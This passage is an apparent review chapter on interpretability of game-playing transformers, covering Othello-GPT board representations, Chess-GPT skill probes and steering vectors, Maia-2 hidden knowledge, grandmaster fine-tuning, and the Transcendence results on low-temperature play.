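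*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) prefers autoencoders to probes for Othello-GPT because, it argues, probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification, while autoencoders separate the model's features more cleanly. It reports features for a disc's colour and for its stability, meaning that no later move can flip it. The paper connects stability with board control and long-term planning. A model trained on random games would have no use for planning, but it could use stability to decide when a disc's colour is final. The preference for autoencoders doesn't conflict with the table, because a method can be worse at recovering the board but better at showing how the model divides it up.

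### One board for two sets of rules

If the model's rules are so specific, one might expect a model that learned two games to keep two separate collections of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this with variants of Othello on the same 8-by-8 board:

| Game | Where a player may move | What happens to enclosed discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | where the move encloses enemy discs | all of them flip |
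| NoMidFlip | as in Classic | only the two at the ends of the enclosed run flip |
| DelFlank | next to one of the player's own discs | they leave the board |
| Iago | as in Classic | as in Classic, but the tokens for the squares are shuffled |

Researchers trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million random games of one Othello variant, or on 40 million games split equally between two. The models trained on two variants did nearly as well on each as the models trained on only one.

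The mixed models use largely the same directions for both boards. Chawla and colleagues found that editing a disc in one game with the probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using that game's own probe. This held even for Classic and DelFlank, where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar (a cosine of about 0.67). For Classic and Iago, the cosine was only about 0.03, but a single rotation of the whole space raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes given the same treatment. The model had therefore learned the same board representation for both games, with one rotated relative to the other.

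Shared directions create a problem when the two games' boards differ. Classic and NoMidFlip give the same position until a player encloses three or more discs in one line. The game f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5, for example, still gives the same board in both. After such a capture, the same record can be legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the best prediction is a mixture of the predictions for each game. If the games are equally likely, with ten legal moves in Classic and eight in NoMidFlip, a move legal only in Classic should get a probability of ½ × 1/10, or 5%. A move legal in both should get 5% plus ½ × 1/8, or 11.25%.

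The model does this with a small additional signal. In layer 4, the MLP writes strongly in places where the two games imply different contents for a square and hardly at all elsewhere. One attention head in layer 5 passes the result on, and the layer 5 MLP uses it. Chawla and colleagues pushed this circuit towards one game or the other, using records that fitted both. They measured how the model divided its probability among moves that only one of the games allows:

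| Push | Classic's share |
|---|---|
| none | 0.48 |
| towards Classic | 0.68 |
| towards NoMidFlip | 0.01 |

Pushing on another head in the same layer did nothing. The effect is lopsided, and the reason is unclear. Removing the circuit only slightly lowered the probability on legal moves in ordinary play, from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

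DelFlank allows so many more moves than Classic that its random games almost never fit Classic for long. Of 20 million such games, about 19,500 would still fit both at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. When a longer record fit both, the model acted as if the game were Classic, and the probe for the DelFlank board got only 67% of squares right at layer 5, compared with 99% for the Classic probe. Pushing the model towards DelFlank at layer 2 or 3 changed its moves and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 76–77%, but pushing at layer 5 was too late.

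These results cover only pairs of games in equal shares and a single model size. In this setting, the model represents positions in both games the same way and uses additional components only for the squares where the rules make a difference.

### After an illegal move

Othello-GPT was trained only on legal moves, so its response to an illegal one is a by-product of how it processes legal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, took legal random games and replaced one move with an illegal one. This move was on an occupied square, on an empty square where it enclosed no discs, or on a square where only the opponent could have moved. They read the model's vector for that move after layer 6.

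A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares.

They also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the vector moves from one token to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

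Here z_t is the vector at move t. The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that move number in legal games, then compares the four moves starting at t with the four before it. Steps tend to be shorter than usual after an illegal move. A random illegal move scored higher on the detector than a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 76% for illegal moves to empty squares that enclosed no discs, and 60% for moves to occupied squares. Using the features of one type of sparse autoencoder instead of the raw vector raised the overall figure to about 75%.

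A plausible reason for the shorter steps is that the model has less of its board to update. Every legal Othello move flips at least one disc, but a move that encloses nothing flips none. That would also explain why the detector works best on moves that enclose nothing. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so this explanation remains a guess. The detector is also too weak to rely on. At the threshold they chose, it catches about two thirds of illegal moves and wrongly flags about a third of legal ones.

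The researchers also had the model generate 1,000 games by sampling each move according to its predicted probabilities, and 885 of the games contained only legal moves. The error rates in earlier sections are lower because they count only the model's top choice.

### Whether "a board" and "many rules" are rivals

Lin and colleagues present their rules as a reason to doubt that the model has learned a succinct algorithm. A reader commenting on their post replied that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of simple rules when examined in detail. A circuit that adds two numbers consists of simple logic gates, none of which adds the numbers on its own. Similarly, a short program that checks every line on an Othello board compiles into a long series of local checks. On this view, the rules are an algorithm carried out in parallel if a short description could generate all of them.

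By that standard, the second half of the computation looks like an algorithm. A one-sentence rule about runs of enemy discs generates all 960 patterns that make a move legal, and the model has a good detector for nearly all of them. A transformer that has to check every line at once would have few other ways to do this.

The first half is harder to defend. The rule for A4 ignores the colours of the discs, has no matching copy a square further along, and is sometimes wrong. No short description of Othello would produce it. Another comment on the post suggests why the model might learn such rules. To compute flips exactly, a module would need its own finished results from earlier moves, but a transformer can't feed those back into it. The module can use only partly computed information about earlier moves, which here means guesses that are probably right. One of the original post's writers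 replied that a collection of such rules might be close to the best this design can do.

The "board" account mostly describes what the middle layers store, while the "many rules" account mostly describes how the model computes the board and what it does with it afterward. The rules that build the position write along the same directions that probes read and edits change, and the decision trees explain the later neurons by what is on the squares. Finding the rules therefore doesn't undermine the editing results.

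An exact procedure for updating the board would be right after every legal game, while a collection of rules would be reliable only in the kinds of position it was learned from. The evidence favours a collection of rules, because the model's representation of the board gets less accurate late in the game, its moves are worse after a pass, and it still makes a few dozen illegal moves in a thousand random games.

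Lin and colleagues proposed a stronger test in 2024, which is to build a model by hand from the rules that researchers have found. If this model matched Othello-GPT's accuracy and failed in the same positions, little of Othello-GPT's behavior would be left for a hidden procedure to explain.

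## Estimating and altering the skill of the players being predicted

Chess-GPT can predict human games better if it has some idea of how strong the players are.

Suppose White has two plausible moves, A and B. Strong players choose A 60% of the time and weak players choose it 20% of the time. The best prediction averages over the possible ratings r, weighted by how well each fits the moves so far:

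P(move | record) = Σ P(r | record) × P(move | record, r)

If strong and weak players are equally common and the record doesn't help distinguish them, the best prediction gives A a probability of 40%, with an average loss of 0.67. If the earlier moves were enough to identify the player as strong or weak, the average loss would fall to 0.59. In random games the last term is the same for every r, so estimating r would not lower the loss.

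Chess players of different strengths make predictably different moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks called Maia, each on Lichess games from a different rating band. Each network predicted moves best for players near its own band. In contrast, when the chess engine Stockfish was limited to looking different numbers of moves ahead, the strongest version best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. Weak players' moves therefore follow patterns that a weakened engine doesn't reproduce.

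Some models receive the players' ratings directly, whereas Chess-GPT has to infer them from the moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess transformer that reads two extra vectors before the first move, one for each player. Each is a blend of a "weak" vector for a rating of 500 and a "strong" vector for 3000, so the vector for a player rated 1500 is 60% weak and 40% strong.

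### Reading ratings from the activations

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from Chess-GPT's activations between turns 25 and 35, since the first few moves reveal little about a player's strength. The average error was 150 points, but the same probe on an untrained network had an error of 215, which made the result less impressive.

Most games in the data have ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe is rarely far wrong. If ratings follow a bell curve and half the games fall in that range, always guessing the middle gives an average error of about 207 points. If two thirds do, the error is about 144, which would be lower than the probe's. The task is also hard because a player rated 1700 and one rated 1900 often play similar games.

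Karvonen then gave the probe an easier question with a clearer answer, whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050.

| Network | Correct, trained | Correct, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

The trained networks contain information about skill that the untrained ones don't. The larger model's probe covers 69% of the distance between the untrained network's accuracy and 100%, by the formula that Garg used for Othello boards. A probe probably can't reach 100%, because a strong player's bad game can look like a weak player's. The test leaves out players rated between 1550 and 2050, so it doesn't show that the model can separate players of similar strength.

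The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer, whereas the board probe peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and layer 12 in the 16-layer model. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves while estimating skill in parallel, then uses the estimate in the last layers to help choose among those moves. The evidence for this is thin. Probes on the untrained networks also improved with depth, so some of the trend may not come from what the model learned.

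Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how the rating given to Maia-3, an 8-layer model that also receives the board, affects which layers matter most. He switched off each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect. As the rating rose, this average moved 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper for moves that attack the king and queen at once. It also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper for blunders, although the model became less likely to play them. In Maia-3, at least, the rating therefore affects how much different layers contribute to a move's score, not only the final choice among candidate moves.

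### Adding and subtracting skill

To test whether the skill estimate affects play, Karvonen used the same kind of vector addition as in his board edits. He averaged Chess-GPT's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, again between turns 25 and 35, and took the difference:

v = average(x, strong players) − average(x, weak players)

Adding v to the residual stream should make the model predict stronger players, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. He applied the change at every token and in several layers. If the change is too large, the model produces illegal moves and then random characters, so he kept it small enough that more than 98% of moves stayed legal.

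The opponent was Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. Games stopped at turn 90, close to the longest record the model can read, and a side then won if Stockfish evaluated it as more than a pawn ahead. In half the tests, games began with 20 random legal moves.

| Model and opening | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
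|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The Elo formula turns these scores into approximate rating differences. Adding the vector raises the larger model's rating by about 23 points in games from the normal start and by about 230 points after a random opening. Subtracting it in games from the normal start lowers the rating by about 490 points.

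The gain from the normal starting position is small, and part of it may be due to chance, since Karvonen reports the best of several settings he tried. He suggests there is little room to improve because the average rating in the training games is 1,690, above the model's own strength. The model already predicts players stronger than itself, and raising their skill further can't make it find moves beyond its ability.

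Subtraction has the largest effects but is a weaker test, since almost any interference makes a model worse at chess. The legal-move rate does rule out the crudest kind of damage. A model that loses nearly every game but still plays legally 98% of the time can follow the rules but has become bad at choosing moves.

Karvonen also built a skill vector from the probe by subtracting its "low skill" direction from its "high skill" direction. After random openings, this vector raised the larger model's score to 42.2%, nearly as much as the averages did, but raised the smaller model's score only to 24.7%.

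### Why a random opening makes the model play badly

After 20 random moves, the larger model's score falls from 69.6% to 16.7%. Damage to its position can't explain the drop, because random moves harm both sides about equally and should push the score towards 50%.

According to Karvonen, the model continues the game as it expects the players to. A random opening is full of moves that strong players don't make, such as leaving pieces where an opponent can take them for nothing or moving the king into the centre on move 5. The record therefore looks like a game between weak players, and a model that predicts their moves well will play weak moves itself. In his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he compares this to the language model GPT-3, which answered nonsense questions with more nonsense because that was a likely continuation of the text.

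He ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This fits the explanation, though the probe could only assign one of two skill levels and had never been trained on games like these. The skill vector is better evidence because it was computed from ordinary games, and adding it multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6 without changing any moves in the record. If the model had simply been unable to handle these positions, adding a vector for strong play should not have helped it find good moves.

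Adding the skill vector restores only about half of the performance lost to the random opening, and Karvonen leaves the reason open. Adding a vector is a crude adjustment, so a better one might bring out more ability, or the model may really be worse at positions unlike those in its training games. The second explanation deserves some weight, because Balogh and Jelasity's chess models broke the rules much more often after random openings, and a skill vector can't correct errors in the model's representation of the board. Measuring the board probe's accuracy on the same games, and how well the model plays when it represents the position correctly, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

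A model's ordinary play is a poor measure of the best play its weights allow. Given the same game record, the same network scores 17% or 43% depending on a vector that contains no information about the board position. A test that uses only the default setting therefore measures both the model's ability and its estimate of the players' skill.

### Knowledge that weak play leaves unused

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this gap with a different kind of model, Maia-2, which receives the board and the players' ratings and predicts what people of that strength would play. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at its highest. They defined a blunder as a move that cuts the player's estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

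Even at low rating settings, the model seems to represent the facts a good move depends on, such as a threat to the queen. Linear probes trained for 172 chess concepts at all 11 rating settings had an average accuracy of about 96%, and for a typical concept accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points between settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others.

They then retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's final vector into move scores and contains 8.2% of its weights. They made a separate output layer for each concept and trained it to choose the best move at every rating setting. On new positions, this had the following effect for ratings below 1200:

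| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found, ratings below 1200 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Strengthening random features | 16.3% |
| Strengthening features related to the concept | 42.7% |
| Retrained output layer | 82.8% |

So the final vector usually contains enough information to find the good move even when the model is set to play like a beginner. The jump to 82.8% overstates this hidden ability somewhat, because the test includes only positions where the model finds the best move at its highest setting, and because each output layer was trained only on positions involving one concept. A layer trained on threats to the queen can learn that the best move usually deals with the threat. Much of the improvement disappeared when Jiao and colleagues used an output layer on positions involving other concepts. The stable probe results are also less surprising in a model that receives the board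 as input than they would be in Chess-GPT, which has to reconstruct it.

The experiment with features is closer to Karvonen's because it changes activations, not weights. It recovered less, but far more than random features did. Together with the skill vector, it is fairly strong evidence that these models can play below their ability when predicting a weak player.

### Players who prefer a corner

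Traits other than skill could also help to predict a player's moves. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* simulated Othello players that each had a favourite corner. A player chose the legal move nearest to its corner 80% of the time, according to a fixed ranking of the squares, and a random legal move the other 20%.

This gives a model much more to gain than ordinary random games do. With ten legal moves, the player chooses its favourite with a probability of 82% and each of the others with a probability of 2%. If the four types each prefer a different move, a model's average loss at that point is 1.80 if it can't tell the types apart and 0.87 if it knows the type. One type can be 41 times as likely as another to play a given move, so the type should be clear within a few moves.

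Baldwin trained a model with the same design as Othello-GPT on 5 million such games. It chose legal moves 99.8% of the time on these games and 98.6% on ordinary random games. A linear probe on the middle layers identified the player's type with 99% accuracy. The same probe reached 93% on a model trained without player types, because a player who prefers the top left corner fills it with discs, so the type can usually be inferred from the board alone. Only the six-point difference suggests that the model represents the type itself.

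Editing the type worked poorly. Baldwin could push a model from "top left" towards "top right" until its highest-ranked move was correct for the new type, but it still ranked the old type's preferred move above the other legal moves. He couldn't switch the preference to the opposite corner. Stronger pushes gave every square a similar probability, legal or not.

The reason seems to be that the direction for the player's type overlaps with the directions for the discs. Changing the activations along the type direction immediately distorted the board that a probe decoded, and later layers then restored the true board. A player's type never changes during a training game, so discs in one corner and a preference for that corner always occur together, and training did not require the model to represent them separately. Rating is less closely tied to any particular arrangement of pieces, which may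 be why Karvonen's vector changed skill while leaving nearly all the moves legal.

### Imitating individual players

Real players also differ in style. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) learns a vector for each chess player's style. It blends two players by averaging their vectors, then estimates the blend's strength by simulating games against the originals. To push a player towards a trait such as endangering the enemy king, it averages the vectors of players who show the trait and subtracts the population average. The skill vector is computed in nearly the same way.

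In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) changed the weights instead. They made ten copies of Karvonen's 16-layer model and trained each further on the games of one grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura, counting only that player's moves towards the loss. They then combined the five best copies using a small trained router that picks two of them at each step of the computation.

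Against Stockfish level 0, with a draw again counted as half a win, the original model scored 54.1% and the ten copies scored between 57.8% and 65.6%. The combined model scored 15 points more than the original. These scores are lower than Karvonen's partly because of a stricter rule that an illegal move lost the game at once. The copies finished only about 78% to 87% of their games without an illegal move. Restricting the five best copies to legal moves raised their scores by 11 to 15 points.

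The grandmasters' games have an average rating of 2,817, but copies trained on them still lose about a third of the points to an opponent rated about 1300. Giving a model stronger players to imitate helps only as far as the model can imitate them. This matches the small effect of the skill vector from the normal starting position.

On games held back from training, the original model matched the grandmasters' moves 46.3% of the time on average. A copy matched its own grandmaster 48.3% of the time, while copies of other grandmasters matched the same player 46.6% of the time. Learning a particular player's style therefore added less than two percentage points. The paper says that each copy does better on its own player than the others do, but its table has one exception. The players mostly choose similar good moves, and the copies' probabilities show the differences between them more clearly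 than their first choices do. In nine cases out of ten, the copy that gave a grandmaster's held-back games the highest probability was the one trained on that grandmaster.

To test whether the players' identities mattered, Frisoni and colleagues built three more combined models from copies trained on random portions of the same games. These models played worse than the combination of individual grandmasters, and their routers rarely favored any two copies strongly. The routers' behavior is unsurprising, since copies trained on random portions are nearly interchangeable. The weaker play is more informative because all the models had the same size and amount of training. It suggests that keeping the grandmasters separate gave the router useful alternatives.

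## Playing better than the players in the training games

The copies of Chess-GPT trained on grandmasters' games play far below the grandmasters. But *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformers trained only on weak players' games play better than any of those players, an effect the paper calls transcendence. This is surprising because a model that predicts moves learns only which moves people play, not which moves are good.

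### Why a perfect copy cannot beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues call the people who produced the data experts, although an expert here may be close to a beginner. In position x, expert i plays move y with probability fᵢ(y|x). If each of k experts contributes equally to the data, the moves in the data follow the average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Each move has a reward r(x, y), for example the chance of winning after it. R(f) is the average reward of a player f over a set of test positions. A model f̂ transcends its data if

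R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

so it has to beat the best expert, not just the average one.

With unlimited data, the model that minimises the training loss is f̄. Its reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's reward. If three players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, a perfect copy of the mixture finds it in 60%.

This proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Suppose instead that one player understands only open positions, another understands only closed ones, and each steers games towards the kind they understand. If the player who understands each kind supplies 90% of the moves in it, the copy finds the best move 90% of the time. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each player alone finds it 50% of the time, so the copy beats both without any further change. Zhang and colleagues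 mention this possibility and leave it to future work. It may matter in chess, since Chess-GPT's estimate of the players' skill shows that a model can use the record to infer whose moves it is predicting.

### Removing one player's lapses

A model usually samples its move from its probabilities, and the temperature τ sets how strongly it favours the likelier ones. If the model gives move y the probability p(y), it plays that move with probability

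p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely moves. In the limit as τ approaches 0, the model always plays its most probable move.

Take a position with 30 legal moves, one of them best, and a player who finds it 60% of the time and otherwise picks a legal move at random. A random pick is also the best move one time in 30, so the player's total probability of playing it is 0.6 + 0.4/30 = 0.613. Each of the other 29 moves has a probability of 0.4/30, or about 0.013. A perfect copy of this player at τ = 0.5 plays the best move with probability

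0.613² / (0.613² + 29 × 0.0133²) ≈ 0.986

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if a player's errors are random, a copy of that player plays better than the original at any low enough temperature. The copy improves by making fewer of these errors, without any knowledge the player lacked.

### A vote among many players

A low-temperature copy of several players can play better than a low-temperature copy of any one of them. Suppose players A and B each find the best move 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time A makes one particular mistake and B makes a different one. A low-temperature copy of A would always make A's mistake, because that is A's most common move. In an equal mixture of the two players, the best move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 30%, so a low-temperature copy of the mixture would always play the best move.

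In another of the paper's propositions, each player plays perfectly in a different kind of position and at random in the rest. With ten players, ten equally common kinds of position and 30 legal moves, each player finds the best move only 13% of the time. Averaged over the players, the best move in every position has a probability of 13% and each other move 3%, so a model that copies this mixture and always plays the most probable move is perfect.

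Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote, although the winning move only needs more votes than any other single move. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare playing at low temperature to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players and always making the move that most of them shout. Each of them blunders now and then, but rarely at the same moment, so the beginner avoids most of the blunders.

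According to the paper, low temperature produces transcendence if and only if the copy that always plays the most popular move has a higher average reward than the best player. This depends on how the players' mistakes are distributed. If 45% of players make the same mistake, 40% find the best move and the other 15% spread over fifteen moves, the copy plays the mistake. The table compares this case with the earlier player whose mistakes are random.

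| Temperature | Random lapses: best move | Shared mistake: best move | Shared mistake: the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 30% | 32% |
| 1 | 61% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 85% | 44% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 44% | 56% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, lowering the temperature by a moderate amount helps a little because it removes the scattered moves. Lowering it any further makes the model worse than the players in the training games.

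Shared mistakes are common in chess. Jiao and colleagues collected positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to play like a beginner, and in many of them the blunder is probably the most popular move among weak players. Low temperature helps overall only if the harm it does in such positions is smaller than the benefit of removing scattered errors, which only an experiment can show.

### Two differences between the theory and the model

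The temperature formula printed in the paper puts the probabilities themselves into the exponential, exp(p(y)/τ), where the usual formula has their logarithms. In the example with 30 legal moves, the printed formula lowers the probability of the best move from 61% to 6% at τ = 1, where nothing should change, and gives only 10% at τ = 0.5. This does not affect the propositions, because they concern temperatures close to 0, where both formulas pick the most probable move. The experiments probably use the usual formula, because the paper describes τ = 1.0 as the original distribution.

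The other difference is that the theory treats a whole move as one output, while Zhang and colleagues trained their chess models to predict one character at a time, as Karvonen did. Suppose players choose d5 30% of the time and each of four knight moves 10% of the time, and the rest of their moves begin with various other characters. Then d5 is the most popular move, but N is the most popular first character, at 40%. At a temperature near 0, the model writes N and plays a knight move that players choose only 10% of the time. So the experiments only approximate a vote on whole moves.

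The theory also assumes that every expert could be asked about every position. In real chess, most positions after about move 15 occur only once, so no group of players has voted on them. The model has to predict from similar games what such a group would play.

### Three models with capped ratings

Zhang and colleagues started with about one billion human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They made three training sets from games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a transformer with 50 million weights on each. They call these models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. The code and the 32-character vocabulary follow Karvonen's, and a model takes 6 to 12 hours to train. Each record puts the result after the last move, so the model can't use it to choose moves.

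At each temperature tested, from 0.001 to 1.5, each model played 100 games against each of Stockfish 16.1's levels 1, 3 and 5, with the engine limited to a tenth of a second per move. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, though a later figure in the paper shows about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Both exceeded every player in their data, but only at low temperature, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 played at about its cap and did not exceed it.

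### Where the improvement comes from

Low temperature could improve every move slightly or a few moves a lot. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. At each of the model's moves, they also sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the probability of winning after each. The model made 38.2 moves per game on average, which gives 382,000 samples.

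| Temperature | Probability of winning after the move | Gain over temperature 1 | Move is the engine's first choice | Move is in the engine's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | – | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 0.99 points | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 2.15 points | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain of 2.15 points comes mostly from a small share of positions, and in some of them the gain exceeds 5 points. In one example, lowering the temperature shifts probability to a rook move that traps the opponent's queen. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that the vote removes many of those blunders. Even at the lowest temperature, the model plays the engine's first choice less than a third of the time.

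The gain per move can't be added up over a game. Over 38 moves it would total 82 points, but a model rated 1450 should score only about 36% against Stockfish level 1, so it can't gain more than about 36 points in total. The engine's estimates are probably based on better play than actually follows. Losing a pawn matters a great deal if both sides play accurately afterwards, but much less if both will blunder again before the end.

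The paper also reports tests outside chess. In a simulated classification task, five experts each used a noisy version of the correct rule. A simple model trained on their answers beat the best expert when the noise was large and the temperature low, as the theory predicts when errors are independent, which they were in this design. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension benchmark. The benchmark result supports the claim that low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show that the models outperform the people who wrote their training text.

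### Why the third model stopped at its cap

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. On this view, weak players mostly fail to use what they know, while stronger players' errors come from shared limits, so a vote can't remove those errors.

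To measure diversity, they calculated how evenly players' choices spread over the legal moves of a position, as normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves)

H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. Its average over about 3,000 common positions in each training set was highest for the 1000 cap and lowest for the 1500 cap.

This ordering fits their explanation, but entropy measures how much players disagree, not whether they disagree about mistakes. The player with random lapses has an entropy of 0.58. If that player's favourite move were a blunder instead of the best move, the entropy would still be 0.58, and low temperature would make the play much worse. The positions are also unrepresentative, because only openings, early middlegames and some endgames occur often enough to measure. Opening choices vary because several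 moves are equally good and players have different tastes.

Another explanation is that a transformer of this size, with this training, may be unable to play much above 1500 on this scale, whoever it learns from. All three models ended up between about 1450 and 1500, even though ChessFormer 1500 learned from games that included better players. A model that reached this limit would exceed a rating cap of 1000 or 1300 but only match a cap of 1500.

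Chess-GPT, which plays below the average rating of 1690 in its training games, also fits this explanation. In Karvonen's tests against Stockfish 16 at level 0, the 16-layer version scored 64% and the 8-layer version 46%. He estimates that level 0 plays at about 1300, which would put the two models' ratings at about 1400 and 1270.

His figure for level 0 comes from the engine's own scale, however, while the ChessFormer ratings are on the Lichess scale. On Lichess, Zhang and colleagues measured Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 at 1552, 1842 and 2142, about 150 points per level. Extending that line downwards puts level 0 at about 1400 and the larger Chess-GPT at about 1500. This is a rough conversion between two versions of the engine, but the result is striking:

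| Model, about 50 million weights | Ratings in its training games | Approximate strength on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | up to 1000 | 1450 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | up to 1300 | 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | up to 1500 | 1500 |
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | average 1690 | 1500 |

Four models of similar design play at about the same strength, although the ratings in their training games differ by hundreds of points. Whether a model shows transcendence therefore depends mainly on the rating cap on its training games. The size explanation predicts that a larger transformer trained on the same games up to 1500 would beat that cap at low temperature, while the diversity explanation predicts that it would not, because the players' shared errors would still limit it.

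### How reliable the ratings are

To rate the models in ChessFormer, Zhang and colleagues first had Stockfish play several hundred games against three Maia networks that have Lichess ratings. This gave them ratings for Stockfish, with margins of 45 to 59 points. They then rated their own models by their results against Stockfish.

All three Stockfish levels were stronger than the models. This makes the ratings less precise, because the models lost most of their games and a lost game says little about how much weaker the loser is. These are the points a player of each rating should score, by the Elo formula:

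| Player's rating | Against level 1, 100 games | Against level 3, 100 games | Against level 5, 100 games | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1300 | 19.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 1450 | 35.7 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 47 |
| 1500 | 42.6 | 12.2 | 2.4 | 57 |

The games against level 5 add almost nothing, but the total scores still distinguish the models from players rated at their caps. A player rated 1000 would score about 5 points and one rated 1450 about 47, and chance typically shifts such totals by only about six points. For ChessFormer 1300, the gap between 24 and 57 is also too large to be due to chance.

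A systematic error in the rating scale is more plausible. A weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person, so a model might score better against it than against people with the same rating. An error of 200 points would erase the result for ChessFormer 1300, but it would take an error of more than 400 points to erase the result for ChessFormer 1000. Games against people on Lichess would test this more directly.

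The low-temperature ratings would probably have been even higher if the models had been restricted to legal moves. Instead, they could write anything, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At temperature 1, five attempts are usually enough because the samples vary. At 0.001, the five are almost always identical, so an illegal top choice nearly always loses the game. If ChessFormer's top choice were illegal as often as the larger Chess-GPT's, 0.2% of the time, it would lose about 7% of 38-move games this way.

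Zhang and Malach write that their main inspiration was Maia 1, an earlier network that consistently plays at about 1500 after training on games by players rated 1100 to 1200. Maia receives the board instead of the move record, so the effect doesn't depend on a model working out the position from the moves.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the result shows "just denoising of errors", with no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, though they expected some readers to take it as a warning about superintelligence. In their setting, the most popular move is by definition one that the players already play.

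### Stronger players and larger models

In October 2026, Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, independently tested one of the three models, ChessFormer 1500, in 200 games against his own transformer, which has 210 million weights and learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. His model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 363 points. His model rated 1837 against a version of Stockfish limited to 2000, so the match puts ChessFormer 1500 at about 1474. This agrees with the original finding that it plays close to its cap. The match did not test the other two models, the only ones for which the original paper claims transcendence.

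Badanin's model always plays its most probable legal move, equivalent to a temperature of 0. Before training, he also removed one source of noise by dropping games that ended on time and cutting the others at the point where the player to move had less than 15 seconds left. Even so, the model's rating of 1837 is close to that of the weakest players in the data. Further training on 26 million games between players rated at least 2200 raised it to 1890, a gain of 53 points that is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the comparison. He warns that the engine's rating scale is not the Lichess scale, so these numbers don't show exactly where the model stands among Lichess players. But raising the minimum player rating by 400 points clearly raised the model's strength by much less.

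The same happened with the grandmasters. In the work of Frisoni and colleagues, the copies with the smallest training sets were the weakest, which suggests that the number of games limited them more than the quality of the play. Their combined model was stronger than any single copy, which resembles the wisdom of the crowd. Averaging the copies' weights did almost as well, coming within about 3 points. But the combined model beat only other models, not the grandmasters who supplied the games.

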